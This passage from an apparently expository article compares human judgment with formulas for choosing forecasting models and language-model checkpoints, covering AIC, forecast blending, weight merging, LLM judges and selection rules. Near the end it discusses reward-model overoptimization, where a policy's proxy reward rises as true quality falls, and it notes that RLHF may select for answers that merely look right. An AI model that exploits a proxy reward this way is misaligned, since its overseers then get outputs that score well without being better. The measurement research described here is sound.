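| AIC | 0.971 | 24.59 |
| One person picking from the list | 1.031 | 23.48 |
| One person stating trend and seasonality | 0.982 | 23.30 |
| Equal blend of all four models | 0.985 | 21.96 |
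| Blend of the two models with the lowest AIC | 0.921 | 23.12 |
| 50-50 blend of AIC's choice and one person's | 0.930 | 22.93 |
| Blend of five people's choices | 0.903 | 21.68 |

On MASE, AIC did better than the people who picked from the list and about as well as those who stated the features. On MAPE, both groups did significantly better than AIC, which did no better than random choice.

Bias probably explains much of this disagreement. The models with the lowest AIC forecast too high by 5.9% on average, compared with 1.5% for people picking from the list and 2.5% for people stating features, and MAPE penalises high forecasts more than low ones. A company that loses money on unsold stock might reasonably care about that bias. But MASE is the fairer measure of accuracy, and by that measure a single person did no better than the formula.

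In both conditions, people chose the worst of the four models significantly less often than AIC did. Petropoulos and colleagues also scored each choice by rank, from three points for the best model to none for the worst, and the average person stating features matched AIC on this scale. AIC must therefore have made up for choosing the worst model more often by ranking higher on the remaining series. This fits what people can learn from short reading sessions, since they can reject a broken checkpoint after much less reading than they need to rank ten good ones.

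AIC and the participants also made different kinds of errors. A model with a trend was the best choice for 14 of the 32 series but had the lowest AIC for only 7, because AIC penalizes complexity and so missed real trends. Participants sometimes saw patterns that did not continue. They chose a trend about half the time, which was slightly too often, and overused seasonality more clearly. A seasonal model was best for only 44% of series, but participants chose seasonality for 65% when picking from the list and 57% when stating features.

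### Skill hardly mattered

Individual scores on the ranking scale ran from 32% to 83%, but most of that spread was probably luck rather than ability. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the variation in MASE and found that differences between series accounted for 82% of it and differences between participants for 0.26%.

The second figure slightly exaggerates the point, because some series are harder to forecast whichever model is chosen. After removing the differences between series, participants still accounted for only about 1.4% of the remaining variation. Over 32 choices, those estimates imply that about a third of the variation in people's average MASE reflected lasting differences between them, and the rest was noise. A company that promoted its top scorer after one such test would mostly be rewarding luck.

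Practitioners did significantly better than students only when stating features, where they had lower MASE. The groups differed little enough that the researchers dropped the participant's role from their statistical model.

The question participants were asked affected accuracy more than their individual skill did. Stating features instead of picking from the list lowered MASE by 0.050, while being one standard deviation better than the average participant lowered it by 0.031. The average person who stated features scored as well as someone at the 75th percentile of those who picked from the list. The researchers had expected such an advantage because earlier work found that people judge better when they can divide a task into smaller parts.

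### How much of the gain comes from blending

The most striking improvements in the table come from combining choices. For the 50-50 blend, the researchers averaged the forecasts of the model with the lowest AIC and the model a participant had chosen. Unlike the 50-50 average of scores in selection theory, this blend keeps both models.

Averaging forecasts helps because errors can cancel. Suppose two sales forecasts are 90 and 120, and actual sales are 100. The forecasts miss by 10 and 20, but their average, 105, misses by only 5. If both forecasts had erred in the same direction, the average would have missed by the mean of the two errors. The absolute error of an average forecast is therefore never larger than the mean absolute error of the individual forecasts, and it is often much smaller.

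The 50-50 blend had a lower MASE than AIC alone in 90% of cases and a lower MAPE in 99%. Blending also made it matter less who chose the model. Among participants who stated features, MASE ranged from 0.882 to 1.196 for their own choices and from 0.864 to 1.000 for the blends. Much of that narrowing is automatic, because half of each blend was the same forecast for everyone.

The blend's accuracy may not have depended on human judgment. Averaging the forecasts of the two models with the lowest AIC gave a MASE of 0.921, slightly better than the 0.930 with a participant's choice, and a MAPE only 0.19 points worse. The 50-50 result is therefore good evidence for combining two plausible models, but weak evidence that participants' choices added anything that the model with the second-lowest AIC would not have.

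Groups did better still. The researchers drew random groups of up to 25 people and weighted each model's forecast by its share of the votes, so if three people out of five chose the seasonal model, its forecast counted for 60%. Almost all groups of five beat AIC on every error measure, as did about three-quarters of groups of two. Average performance stopped improving at around 20 people.

The equal blend of all four models helps to separate the effect of judgment from the effect of forecast errors cancelling out. Choosing a model at random gives an expected MASE of 1.104, the average of the four models' scores. Averaging the four forecasts lowered this to 0.985 without any information about which model was best, about the same as the 0.982 of the average participant who stated features. Going from one such participant to a random group of five lowered the MASE to 0.903. Cancellation accounts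 for all of that improvement, because the members of a random group are no better on average than a single random person.

Human judgment still added something, because weighting the four models by five people's votes worked better than weighting them equally. The group's blend beat the equal blend by 0.082 on MASE, but by only 0.28 percentage points on MAPE, out of a total lead over AIC of 2.91 points. The value of the group's judgment therefore ranges from substantial to negligible depending on the measure, while blending helps on both. *Another look at forecast selection and combination* (Kourentzes, Barrow and Petropoulos, 2019) also finds substantial evidence that combining forecasts reduces error.

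A group that must settle on one model loses most of this benefit. The researchers tested this by using the model with the most votes and blending only when there was a tie. On average, voting still beat AIC, but it was less accurate than the weighted blend, and its performance varied a lot from group to group even when the groups were large. Releasing one checkpoint is more like voting than blending, unless the team merges the checkpoints its readers preferred.

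### Whether the result would hold for other series

The researchers chose the 32 series by hand. In half of them, the one of the four models with the lowest AIC best predicted the hidden year. Across all 1,428 monthly series in the M3-Competition, that was true only 36% of the time. Petropoulos and colleagues therefore argue that their sample favoured AIC and may have understated the advantage of human judgment.

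That argument is incomplete because it is based on how often AIC chose the wrong model, not on how large the resulting forecast errors were. AIC identified the best model for half of the series and still had a MAPE no better than random choice, so its choices for the other half must have been considerably worse than random on that measure. If the errors from its wrong choices were unusually large in this sample, the selection could have hurt AIC overall, even with a success rate above the usual one, so the direction of the bias is uncertain.

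A more basic problem is that the experiment used only 32 series. With 693 participants, it gives a precise estimate of how people perform on those series, but adding participants would not show how they perform on others. AIC made only 32 choices. Its lead of 0.011 in MASE over people who stated features could easily reverse on another 32 series, and so could some of the other small gaps in the table.

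In a follow-up study, *Brain imaging and forecasting* (2019), Han, Wang and colleagues did not select series by whether AIC had succeeded on them. They took the 100 longest yearly series from the same competition and used two models, one with a trend and one without. Forty students saw each series for four seconds and then had up to four more seconds to answer. In one task they chose between the two models' forecasts. In the other they said whether the series had a trend, and their answer determined which model was used.

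The model with the lower AIC gave the better forecast for 59 of the 100 series. People were right 51.0% of the time when choosing a forecast and 53.5% when judging the trend. Always choosing the model without a trend would have been right 51% of the time, so the students who compared forecasts did no better than that. Judging the trend led to the right model 65% of the time in the least noisy third of trials, compared with 46% and 49% in the two noisier thirds.

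These results favour the formula, but the test was hard on people because they had only eight seconds and the researchers counted a missing answer as wrong. Even AIC's 59% is less than two standard errors above chance, because the test used only 100 series. Together, the two experiments suggest that one person looking at a chart does about as well as AIC when they have time and a well-designed question, and somewhat worse when they don't.

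AIC is also only one automatic way to choose a forecasting model. A forecaster with enough data can hold back the last year, use each model to predict it and keep the model with the smallest error, much as developers do with validation sets. Petropoulos and colleagues note that this method, unlike AIC, can test forecasts over the horizon the company cares about. They didn't include it in their comparison, so people who beat AIC might not beat the best automatic method available.

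Participants also lacked information that a manager might have at work, such as where the data came from or news of a coming promotion or a lost customer. The experiment tested whether people can read patterns in a chart. People with relevant knowledge might do better, but they would also cost more. A large retailer may need millions of forecasts, so the researchers recommend saving human choice for products that are both important and hard to forecast, with about five managers choosing for each.

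### Why looking at a forecast might help

Petropoulos and colleagues offer an explanation for why people can compete with AIC. AIC depends on how well a model fits past data, and fitting usually minimises the error one month ahead. A model that is best one month ahead will also be best twelve months ahead if it describes the process correctly, but real models only approximate the process. People can look at the twelve-month forecast itself. The researchers suggest that people extend the series in their heads and reject any model whose forecast looks implausible, even though they don't yet know the true figures.

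This would explain why people avoided the worst model. A formula may give a good score to a model that fits five years of sales closely and then predicts a steep decline, but someone looking at the chart can see that the decline makes no sense. Validation loss can mislead developers about checkpoints in a similar way. *Forecast Selection and Representativeness* (2023) turned the idea into a statistical criterion.

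The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Showing people the AIC values or the fit to past data made little difference, as one would expect if they were mainly judging the forecasts. But picking from the list was the task most like judging forecasts, and the people who did it performed worse than those who had to name patterns in the data. In the follow-up by Han and colleagues, the students who judged the trend saw no forecasts, and they were right slightly more often than those who compared two forecast lines, though the difference was not statistically significant.

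Han and colleagues also recorded the students' brain activity. A signal they use to measure mental effort was stronger when the students chose between forecasts than when they judged whether a series had a trend. They suggest that choosing is harder because people must form their own expectation, remember it and match it to one of two lines, neither of which may fit. Judging a trend only requires comparing the series with a familiar category. If they are right, people may choose better when they answer a specific question about each candidate than when they ask themselves which looks best.

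## Other studies of judgment against formulas, and how far they carry over to AI

In other experiments, people have also chosen forecasting models reasonably well. In *Using judgment to select and adjust forecasts from statistical models* (De Baets and Harvey, 2020), 191 people picked the model they thought performed best. Their picks gave better forecasts than an average of all the models, and the picks did better still when the models differed more in quality and the data were less noisy.

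Picking beat averaging, even though blending did very well in the experiment by Petropoulos and colleagues. This may be because averaging works badly when one model is much worse than another. Suppose model A forecasts 2 units too low and model B 10 units too high. Their average is 4 too high, so anyone who picks A more than three times in four will beat it. If B were only 3 too high, the average would be half a unit too high, and even someone who always picked A would do worse. Neighbouring checkpoints from one training run are usually closer to the second case.

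In De Baets and Harvey's second experiment, 161 people each made a forecast, saw a model's forecast and could then revise their own. Better models influenced the final forecasts more, and people followed the good models more readily as they gained experience.

People may also be able to tune a model by hand. Petropoulos and Spiliotis (2025), in *Judgmental selection of parameters for simple forecasting models*, compared people with algorithms at setting the parameter that controls how quickly simple exponential smoothing responds to new data. Their results suggest that human judgment could improve accuracy, but the participants showed anchoring, a tendency to stay too close to a value they had already seen.

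### A rule that imitates looking at the forecast

If people choose well because they notice when a forecast looks wrong, a program might be able to make the same check. Petropoulos and Siemsen (2023), in *Forecast Selection and Representativeness*, built a selection rule on this idea. Their rule compares forecasts of the future with actual figures from the past, so it can assess a forecast before the outcome is known. Standard rules instead compare each forecast with the actual figure for the same period.

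A simplified version of the idea would add up the gaps between the next $h$ forecasts and the last $h$ actual figures:

$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{h} \left|f_{T+i} - y_{T+i-h}\right|$$

Here $T$ is the latest period, $f$ is a forecast and $y$ is an actual figure. If sales in the last four quarters were 90, 110, 90 and 110, a flat forecast of 100 has a $D$ of 40. A seasonal forecast of 92, 108, 92 and 108 has a $D$ of 8, which is better. This simplified version would wrongly penalise a correct forecast of steady growth, because growing sales should differ from last year's. The published criterion accounts for trends and includes a discounting factor.

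The online appendix to *Forecast Selection and Representativeness* compares the representativeness criterion with two others on artificial series, for which the right type of model is known. The others are cross-validation, which tests forecasts on data held back from fitting, and AICc, a version of AIC with an extra penalty for small samples. On series of 20 observations, representativeness detected real trends and seasonal patterns more often than either of them. Its advantage was smaller with 80 observations. When a series had no pattern, representativeness and cross-validation both selected an unnecessarily complex model more often than AICc did. Participants in the 2018 experiment made a similar mistake when they saw seasonality that didn't continue.

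The appendix also derives why AICc misses real patterns. Take a series that rises by $\gamma$ in every other period and has noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $n$ observations, the expected AICc favours the seasonal model over a flat one only if

$$\ln\left(1+\frac{\gamma^2}{4\sigma^2}\right) > \frac{2(n-1)}{(n-2)(n-3)}$$

With a rise of 10 units and 20 observations, the evidence for the pattern outweighs the penalty for complexity only if the noise has a standard deviation below about 13.8. With 80 observations, the limit rises to about 30.6. In a short, noisy series, the penalty therefore outweighs the evidence even when the pattern is real.

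Petropoulos and Siemsen also tested the criterion on 103,830 series from forecasting competitions, ranging from yearly to hourly, and report evidence that it can improve forecasts. They expected smaller differences on real series than on artificial ones because real patterns change. The result somewhat weakens the case for human choice, because a program can apply the criterion to millions of forecasts. Chatbot developers already have simple equivalents, such as programs that flag responses for repeating themselves or switching language halfway through.

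### Where formulas usually win

Psychologists have compared human judgment with formulas for decades, and the results have mostly favoured the formulas. In a clinical prediction, a person weighs the evidence in their head, as a doctor might after reading a patient's file. In a mechanical prediction, a fixed procedure weighs it, for example by giving each item in the file a set number of points. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled studies of human health and behaviour that compared the two. Mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, while clinical predictions were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In roughly half of the studies, the two methods were about equally accurate.

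These studies compare ways of combining evidence, which people can still supply. For example, a nurse's rating of a patient's mood could be one input to a formula. In the 2018 forecasting experiment, people did better when they only reported trend and seasonality and a rule turned their answers into a model. Similarly, a team choosing a checkpoint could ask readers to mark specific faults in each response, then add up the marks using weights fixed beforehand.

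Companies often combine the two methods by letting people alter a formula's forecast. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts from three manufacturers and a retailer, where planners could change the statistical forecast before the company used it. Their changes improved average accuracy at three of the four companies. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier paper from the same project, gives the errors before and after the changes.

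| Adjustment | Number | Mean error before → after (%) | Median error before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 4,013 | 29.1 → 39.6 | 20.2 → 17.6 |
| Manufacturers, downward | 3,392 | 46.9 → 26.6 | 20.7 → 15.7 |
| Retailer, upward | 3,049 | 32.1 → 64.9 | 21.2 → 43.2 |
| Retailer, downward | 2,409 | 40.9 → 28.5 | 25.0 → 20.9 |

The mean errors are mean absolute percentage errors (MAPEs) with the most extreme values trimmed. Downward changes to the forecasts improved accuracy everywhere, but upward changes raised the mean error. Part of this difference arises because MAPE is biased towards low forecasts. At the manufacturers, upward changes lowered the median error, so a minority of very optimistic forecasts must have caused most of the increase in the mean.

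Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, put the manufacturers' net gain from all adjustments at 3.6 percentage points. Banning upward changes would have raised it to about 9 points, averaged over all 7,405 forecasts that the manufacturers' planners altered. The paper gives a figure of over 20 points, but that is the average gain per downward change.

The size of a change mattered too. The manufacturers' planners moved the forecast in the right direction with 55% of their relatively small upward changes, compared with 74% of larger ones. For downward changes, the figures were 63% and 79%. Fildes and Goodwin think planners make large changes only when they have good information, such as news of a coming promotion, because a large change takes nerve. Small changes often reflected little more than a wish to contribute. OTexts' *Judgmental adjustments*, a chapter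 of an online forecasting textbook, accordingly advises forecasters to adjust a forecast only when they have important information that the model lacks.

People also easily find explanations for random movements. Fildes and Goodwin repeat a story about the day in 2003 when news broke of Saddam Hussein's capture. US Treasury bond prices rose, then fell half an hour later, and Bloomberg News attributed both moves to the capture. Someone comparing two checkpoints could make the same mistake, because a single checkpoint usually gives different responses when asked the same question twice. A team could measure this by occasionally showing its readers two responses from the same checkpoint and counting how often they report a clear difference.

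The retailer's results make its planners look terrible, which is partly unfair. Many of them were estimating how much stock would be enough in all but the most extreme weeks, which is naturally a higher number than the most likely sales. A reader's judgment of a checkpoint can differ from its benchmark score for the same reason. If the reader wants a chatbot that rarely embarrasses the company and the benchmark measures average accuracy, the difference isn't evidence that either is wrong.

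### Choosing a prediction and altering one

Choosing among forecasts limits how much harm a person can do. If two models forecast sales of 100 and 110, someone choosing between them can't end up with 150, but a planner who types in a new figure can. Tuning a smoothing parameter falls in between, since any value from 0 to 1 keeps the estimated level between the old level and the latest figure. These limits may be one reason people did well in the selection experiments while the planners' upward changes went so wrong.

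Picking a checkpoint limits the possible harm in the same way. A reader can do no worse than pick the worst checkpoint on the list, which was typically 3.5 points less accurate than the best in the runs that Chang and colleagues studied. A developer who reads some samples and then rewrites the reward or changes the training data is closer to the planners, because the harm has no such limit. The field study is more relevant evidence for that kind of intervention.

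The psychological studies are harder to dismiss, because a reader who forms an overall impression of a checkpoint from thirty responses is combining evidence in their head, as clinicians do when they make predictions. Grove and colleagues' results are therefore a reason to be wary of overall impressions, even when the reader has noticed all the right things. However, people in these studies produced predictions instead of choosing among finished ones, so the limit on harm didn't apply.

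### Where chatbots differ from forecasts

A sales forecast can eventually be checked against actual sales. Some of a chatbot's work can be checked in a similar way, such as maths problems with known answers or code that must pass tests, and there the comparison with forecasting is close. For advice, explanations or conversation, often no later event settles which response was better. De Baets and Harvey's participants could learn from records of past performance which models to follow, but someone who picks a checkpoint for its tone may never find out whether they were right. Formulas also lose some of their advantage. A statistical formula for predicting relapse usually gets its weights from patients whose outcomes are known, but a developer who averages ten benchmarks seldom has comparable data on how much each one matters to users.

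Forecasters can also see everything they are choosing, because a chart shows all twelve numbers in a twelve-month forecast. A chatbot can receive an unlimited variety of prompts, so even a hundred responses are a tiny sample of its behaviour. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* describes a fault that ordinary reading would almost certainly miss. On a task of finding the most common words in a text, one model matched another of the same design on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. At 256,000 tokens and above, it scored about 3%, while the other scored 60% to 64%. To notice this, a reader would have to paste in hundreds of pages and know the correct answer. A summary score can also hide such a fault, since the average gap across all 13 tasks in the test was only 6.8 points.

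Forecasting models also aren't trained to please the person choosing between them. Exponential smoothing fits its parameters to past sales, regardless of how convincing the forecast looks on a chart. RLHF rewards responses that people like, so a chatbot's answer may look right partly because training selected for that appearance. The check that Petropoulos and Siemsen automated is informative because nobody had optimised the forecasts to pass it. A similar check on a chatbot's style would be weaker evidence of quality.

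### Averaging weights instead of choosing

Much of the gain in the forecasting experiments came from blending, but text is harder to average than numbers. A developer could run several checkpoints at once and average their probabilities for each next token, at several times the computing cost. A cheaper method is to average the weights themselves:

$$\bar{\theta} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,\theta_i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i = 1$$

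where $\theta_i$ stands for all the weights of checkpoint $i$ and $w_i$ is its share of the average. The result is a single model that costs no more to run than any of the originals.

Averaging two models' weights can give a different result from averaging their outputs. Imagine a model that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. Weights of 1 and 4 multiply the input by 4, and so do weights of 4 and 1. Averaging the two sets gives 2.5 and 2.5, so the merged model multiplies by 6.25. If one model has weights of 2 and 2 and the other has 2.1 and 1.9, they multiply by 4 and 3.99, and the merged model multiplies by 3.9975, close to their average of 3.995. Merging is therefore safest for checkpoints that are already similar, such as neighbours from the same run.

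Merging checkpoints seems to help most while the learning rate is still high and each update changes the weights substantially. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the technical report on an NVIDIA language model, compares merged and ordinary checkpoints on 12 benchmarks throughout pretraining. While the learning rate was constant, the merged checkpoints scored 2 to 4 points higher on average. The gain disappeared as the developers lowered the learning rate. They tried three merges at each point and reported the best, which slightly overstates the gain, but the benefit was large enough that they used a merge as the base for the finished chat model.

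*Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026), a study of training models on long texts, found a similar benefit from averaging checkpoints. It measured perplexity on long texts (the exponential of validation loss, so lower is better). The last checkpoint scored 3.623, and an average weighted toward recent checkpoints scored 3.472, about 4% lower. More elaborate merging methods did worse than this average. One of them, TIES, scored 3.795 at its best setting, which was worse than the last checkpoint alone.

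The results for the German and English model show that merging may add little once the learning rate is low. Its developers had already cut the rate to a hundredth of its peak when they saved the checkpoint they selected. Their best merge raised accuracy in German from 80.10% to 80.34% and lowered it in English from 77.39% to 77.28%. The team also ranked all the candidates on four scores and averaged the ranks, with lower being better. The merge averaged 3.00 and the selected checkpoint 9.25. The team kept its original checkpoint anyway, which seems reasonable because the ranks greatly exaggerated tiny differences in the scores.

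*A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes averaging the last six checkpoints of pretraining, saved about 1.6 billion tokens apart, and reports that the result was stronger than any one of the six. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes two ways to choose which models to average. A "uniform soup" averages every candidate. A "greedy soup" starts with one model and adds another only if the new average scores better on held-out data. The greedy version has consistently done better in tests on image recognition, so a metric can still be useful for choosing which models to include.

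Reward models are easier to combine because each one outputs a number. A developer can average their scores, as a forecaster averages forecasts, or average their weights. *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on merged reward models, cites earlier work in which averaging the weights of reward models trained under different conditions improved reliability on unfamiliar data. Neither kind of averaging removes a bias that all the reward models share, such as a preference for long answers.

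## Controlled tests of automated rules for picking checkpoints

Language-model developers can test selection rules much as forecasting researchers tested AIC. They save every checkpoint from a training run, use each rule to pick one, and score the chosen checkpoints on new questions. Choosing by validation loss has done badly in such tests. Several other rules have done better, but they have not reliably beaten simply using the last checkpoint.

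### Early doubts about validation loss

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that when OpenAI fine-tuned InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, validation loss got worse after the first epoch, or full pass through the training examples. More epochs still improved both the reward model's scores and human ratings, so the team chose its final fine-tuned model by reward-model score on held-out prompts.

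*LIMA* (2023), a paper on fine-tuning with a small set of examples, describes the same pattern. As training went on, perplexity rose on 2,000 held-out examples from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, which is normally a sign of overfitting. But the model's answers improved, according to the researchers and ChatGPT, which graded them on a six-point scale. The researchers had no metric they trusted, so they picked checkpoints by hand using 50 examples. In describing this choice, they don't compare the hand-picked checkpoints with the last ones or with those ChatGPT scored highest, so the paper gives stronger evidence against relying on perplexity than for picking checkpoints by hand.

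Validation loss can mislead because a few very low probabilities can outweigh many high ones. For example, if a reference answer has ten tokens, checkpoint A might give each correct token a probability of 0.4 and some wrong token 0.5. Its loss is 0.92, but it would get all ten tokens wrong if it always chose the most likely one. Checkpoint B might give nine of the correct tokens a probability of 0.95 and the tenth 0.0001. Its loss is higher, at 0.97, but it would get nine tokens right. Missing the tenth may also be harmless, since a different word is often just as good as the one in the reference answer. Repeated passes through a small dataset tend to make a model more confident, so late checkpoints may look more like B.

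### Beating validation loss and beating the last checkpoint

Chang and colleagues published a much more careful test in September 2026. They fine-tuned open models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 2,700 examples of maths or commonsense reasoning. The main set of 75 runs produced 1,038 checkpoints. The researchers applied every rule to the same finished checkpoints and scored the selected ones on separate test questions.

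The study examines separately whether a rule chooses better when it has more validation questions, whether it beats validation loss, and whether it beats keeping the last checkpoint, because a rule can pass the first two tests and fail the third.

In the main set, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was 0.76 percentage points less accurate than the last one (95% interval: 0.22 to 1.32). When the researchers kept only every fourth checkpoint, plus the last, the one with the lowest validation loss was still 0.57 points less accurate than the last.

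The main alternative, the accuracy rule, was to have each checkpoint answer the validation questions and keep the one with the most correct answers. The table gives the resulting change in test accuracy, in percentage points with 95% intervals. The 60 maths runs overlap with the main set.

| Comparison | Maths, 60 runs | Commonsense, 12 new runs | Larger maths validation set, 12 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
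| All validation questions against only 32 | +0.32 (0.10 to 0.56) | +0.87 (0.55 to 1.32) | +0.40 (0.06 to 0.66) |
| Accuracy rule against validation loss | +0.71 (0.25 to 1.22) | +1.05 (0.47 to 1.39) | +0.45 (−0.10 to 1.00) |
| Accuracy rule against the last checkpoint | +0.01 (−0.33 to 0.35) | +0.09 (−0.06 to 0.22) | +0.35 (−0.36 to 1.34) |

Nearly all of the accuracy rule's 0.71-point advantage over validation loss in maths arose because validation loss picked worse checkpoints than the last one. In the same 60 runs, its picks scored 0.70 points below the last checkpoint, while the accuracy rule's picks scored 0.01 points above it. The accuracy rule beat the last checkpoint in 9 of the 19 combinations of model and training settings and did worse in 10.

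The commonsense result deserves extra weight because Chang and colleagues fixed the protocol before training the 12 models and chose the checkpoints before scoring them on the test. Its interval for the gain over the last checkpoint is also the narrowest of the three, with an upper end below a quarter of a point. However, the 12 runs covered only four combinations of model and settings, so the interval is weak evidence about other models.

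A third rule, which needed no answer key, found the most common answer to each question among all the checkpoints in a run, then kept the checkpoint that agreed with those answers most often. In the 60 maths runs, its picks scored 0.85 points higher than those chosen by validation loss and 0.15 points higher than the last checkpoint (interval −0.08 to 0.37). The rule should work well when the checkpoints make different mistakes and badly when most of them make the same one.

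The separate test questions were essential because most of the apparent benefit of picking the most accurate checkpoint was the winner's curse, the bias that comes from choosing and scoring a checkpoint on the same questions. In the split-half check, the most accurate checkpoint beat the last one by 1.33 points on the half used for choosing, but by only 0.05 points on the other half.

Any method of choosing checkpoints, human or automated, should therefore be compared with always using the last one. Suppose a team switches from validation loss to reading samples and finds that its models improve by 0.7 points. It might have got the whole improvement by always using the last checkpoint.

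### How much a perfect choice could gain

In these runs, a perfect selector would probably have gained less than a point of accuracy on average over using the last checkpoint. On the full test set, the top-scoring checkpoint of each run beat the last one by an average of 0.97 points, and some of that difference is luck. The median gap between the best and worst checkpoints was larger, at 3.5 points, but most of it was between the worst checkpoint and the last one.

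A likely reason is that the researchers lowered the learning rate steadily during each run. Late updates were small, so the last few checkpoints were probably very similar. Picking a checkpoint might help more in runs that keep a high learning rate to the end, or on tasks where quality depends on more than a correct final answer.

None of the controlled tests of selection rules covered here, including the one by Chang and colleagues, had a group of people who chose checkpoints by reading responses. The earlier work that Chang and colleagues review also includes no trial comparing such readers with an automated rule. A newer trial may exist, but these experiments provide no direct evidence on whether inspection beats an automated rule.

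These tests provide some indirect evidence about vibe checks, because 32 questions is about as much as many people read in one. With 32 questions, the accuracy rule chose maths checkpoints that were 0.31 points worse than the last checkpoint, though the interval, from −0.71 to 0.06, just includes zero. In the commonsense runs, its choices were about 0.78 points worse. A reader who correctly marked the same 32 answers right or wrong would have made the same choices. To do better, the reader would have to use information that the marks leave out, such as whether a wrong answer came from a sound method with one arithmetic slip, or whether a right answer was a lucky guess.

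Adding human readers to this design would be fairly simple, since they could work from stored responses, but the trial would need to be large. Nineteen combinations of model and settings gave an interval of about a third of a point either way, and halving it would take roughly four times as many combinations. A smaller trial could easily miss an advantage of 0.2 points for human readers.

### Choosing with an LLM judge

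Kaur, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Instruct-SkillMix*, chose checkpoints with an LLM judge. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 4,000 synthetic examples for 15 epochs and saved a checkpoint after each. GPT-4-Turbo compared each checkpoint's responses with reference responses on 100 held-out prompts. The final test was AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark of 805 prompts. Both win rates below are corrected for response length.

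| Epoch | Validation loss | Win rate on held-out prompts (%) | Win rate on AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.18 | 20.4 | 16.5 |
| 5 | 1.30 | 37.0 | 28.2 |
| 10 | 2.11 | 39.5 | 28.8 |
| 11 | 2.19 | 52.8 | 29.8 |
| 12 | 2.23 | 42.8 | 28.1 |
| 15 | 2.24 | 44.1 | 30.8 |

The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, epoch 2, had a win rate of 16.5% on AlpacaEval. The checkpoint the judge ranked highest, epoch 11, had a win rate of 29.77%. That advantage is far larger than any Chang and colleagues found, but the last checkpoint did slightly better, at 30.8%.

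The judge's preference for epoch 11 over its neighbours was probably luck. A win rate from 100 prompts has a standard error of about 5 points, and epoch 11's 10-point lead over epoch 12 shrank to 1.7 points on AlpacaEval. Every checkpoint from epoch 7 onwards scored between 28.1% and 30.8% on AlpacaEval, with an average of 29.7%. The 100 prompts were enough to rule out the first few epochs, but a random pick from the later ones would have done about as well as the judge's choice.

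The checkpoint choice and the final test also used the same judge, and both compared responses with references from GPT-4-Turbo, which also wrote the training examples. If the judge favours responses in its own style, checkpoints that imitate that style more closely would have gained on both the held-out prompts and AlpacaEval. The results are good evidence that a judge's win rates on one set of prompts predict its win rates on another, but weaker evidence that users would prefer epoch 11 to epoch 2 by anything like 13 points. They also come from a single training run.

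In *Dynamics of Instruction Fine-Tuning for Chinese Large Language Models* (2023), Song, Zhou and colleagues needed to score nearly 500 checkpoints, which would have produced far too many answers for people to read. For open-ended questions, they took a correct answer and wrote corrupted versions by hand. Some had a changed number or technical term, and others were fluent but ignored the instruction. A checkpoint scored a point if it gave the correct answer a lower perplexity than every corrupted one.

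Comparing the probabilities a checkpoint gives to good and bad answers fixes part of what is wrong with validation loss. An overconfident checkpoint may give both kinds of answer low probabilities but still give the good ones higher probabilities than the bad ones. People also need to judge the answers only once, and a program can then use those judgements to test every checkpoint. But a model may give good answers higher probabilities without being able to write them. Song and colleagues used the method but did not test it against other selection rules.

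### When training has already raised the score

In the fine-tuning experiments, the rules chose checkpoints by accuracy or win rate, which training did not directly optimise. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the easiest score to choose by is the reward that training optimises. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured how true quality changes as that reward rises.

Human ratings would have been too expensive, so researchers at OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its "gold" score as true quality. They used this model to label pairs of responses, trained smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels, and then optimised against the proxies. The gold score was measured in standard deviations and averaged zero at the start.

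They measured how far optimisation had gone by the square root of the KL divergence between the current policy $\pi$ and the initial one:

$$d=\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$$

For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence depends only on n and equals $\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$, where log is the natural logarithm. Two simple formulas fitted the gold scores:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

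The constants α and β take different values for each method and each proxy. In both formulas, α sets how quickly quality improves at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's flaws come to outweigh the improvement. The researchers fitted the first formula to samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is $\alpha-2\beta d$, so

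$$d^*_{\text{bon}}=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R^*_{\text{bon}}=\frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta$, so

$$d^*_{\text{RL}}=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}, \qquad R^*_{\text{RL}}=\beta\,d^*_{\text{RL}}$$

The whole gain has disappeared by twice the peak distance for best-of-n, and by about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning.

With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at 1.00 when d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 and corresponds to choosing from about 147 responses. The score is 0.83 when choosing from 10 responses, 0.95 from 1,000, and 0.66 from 60,000. Over-optimisation sets in slowly here because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of responses.

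For reinforcement learning, take α = 0.6 and β = 0.25. Quality then peaks at d = 4.06, a KL divergence of about 16. In the experiments without a KL penalty, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so checkpoints saved at regular intervals might look like this:

| Checkpoint | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.24 |

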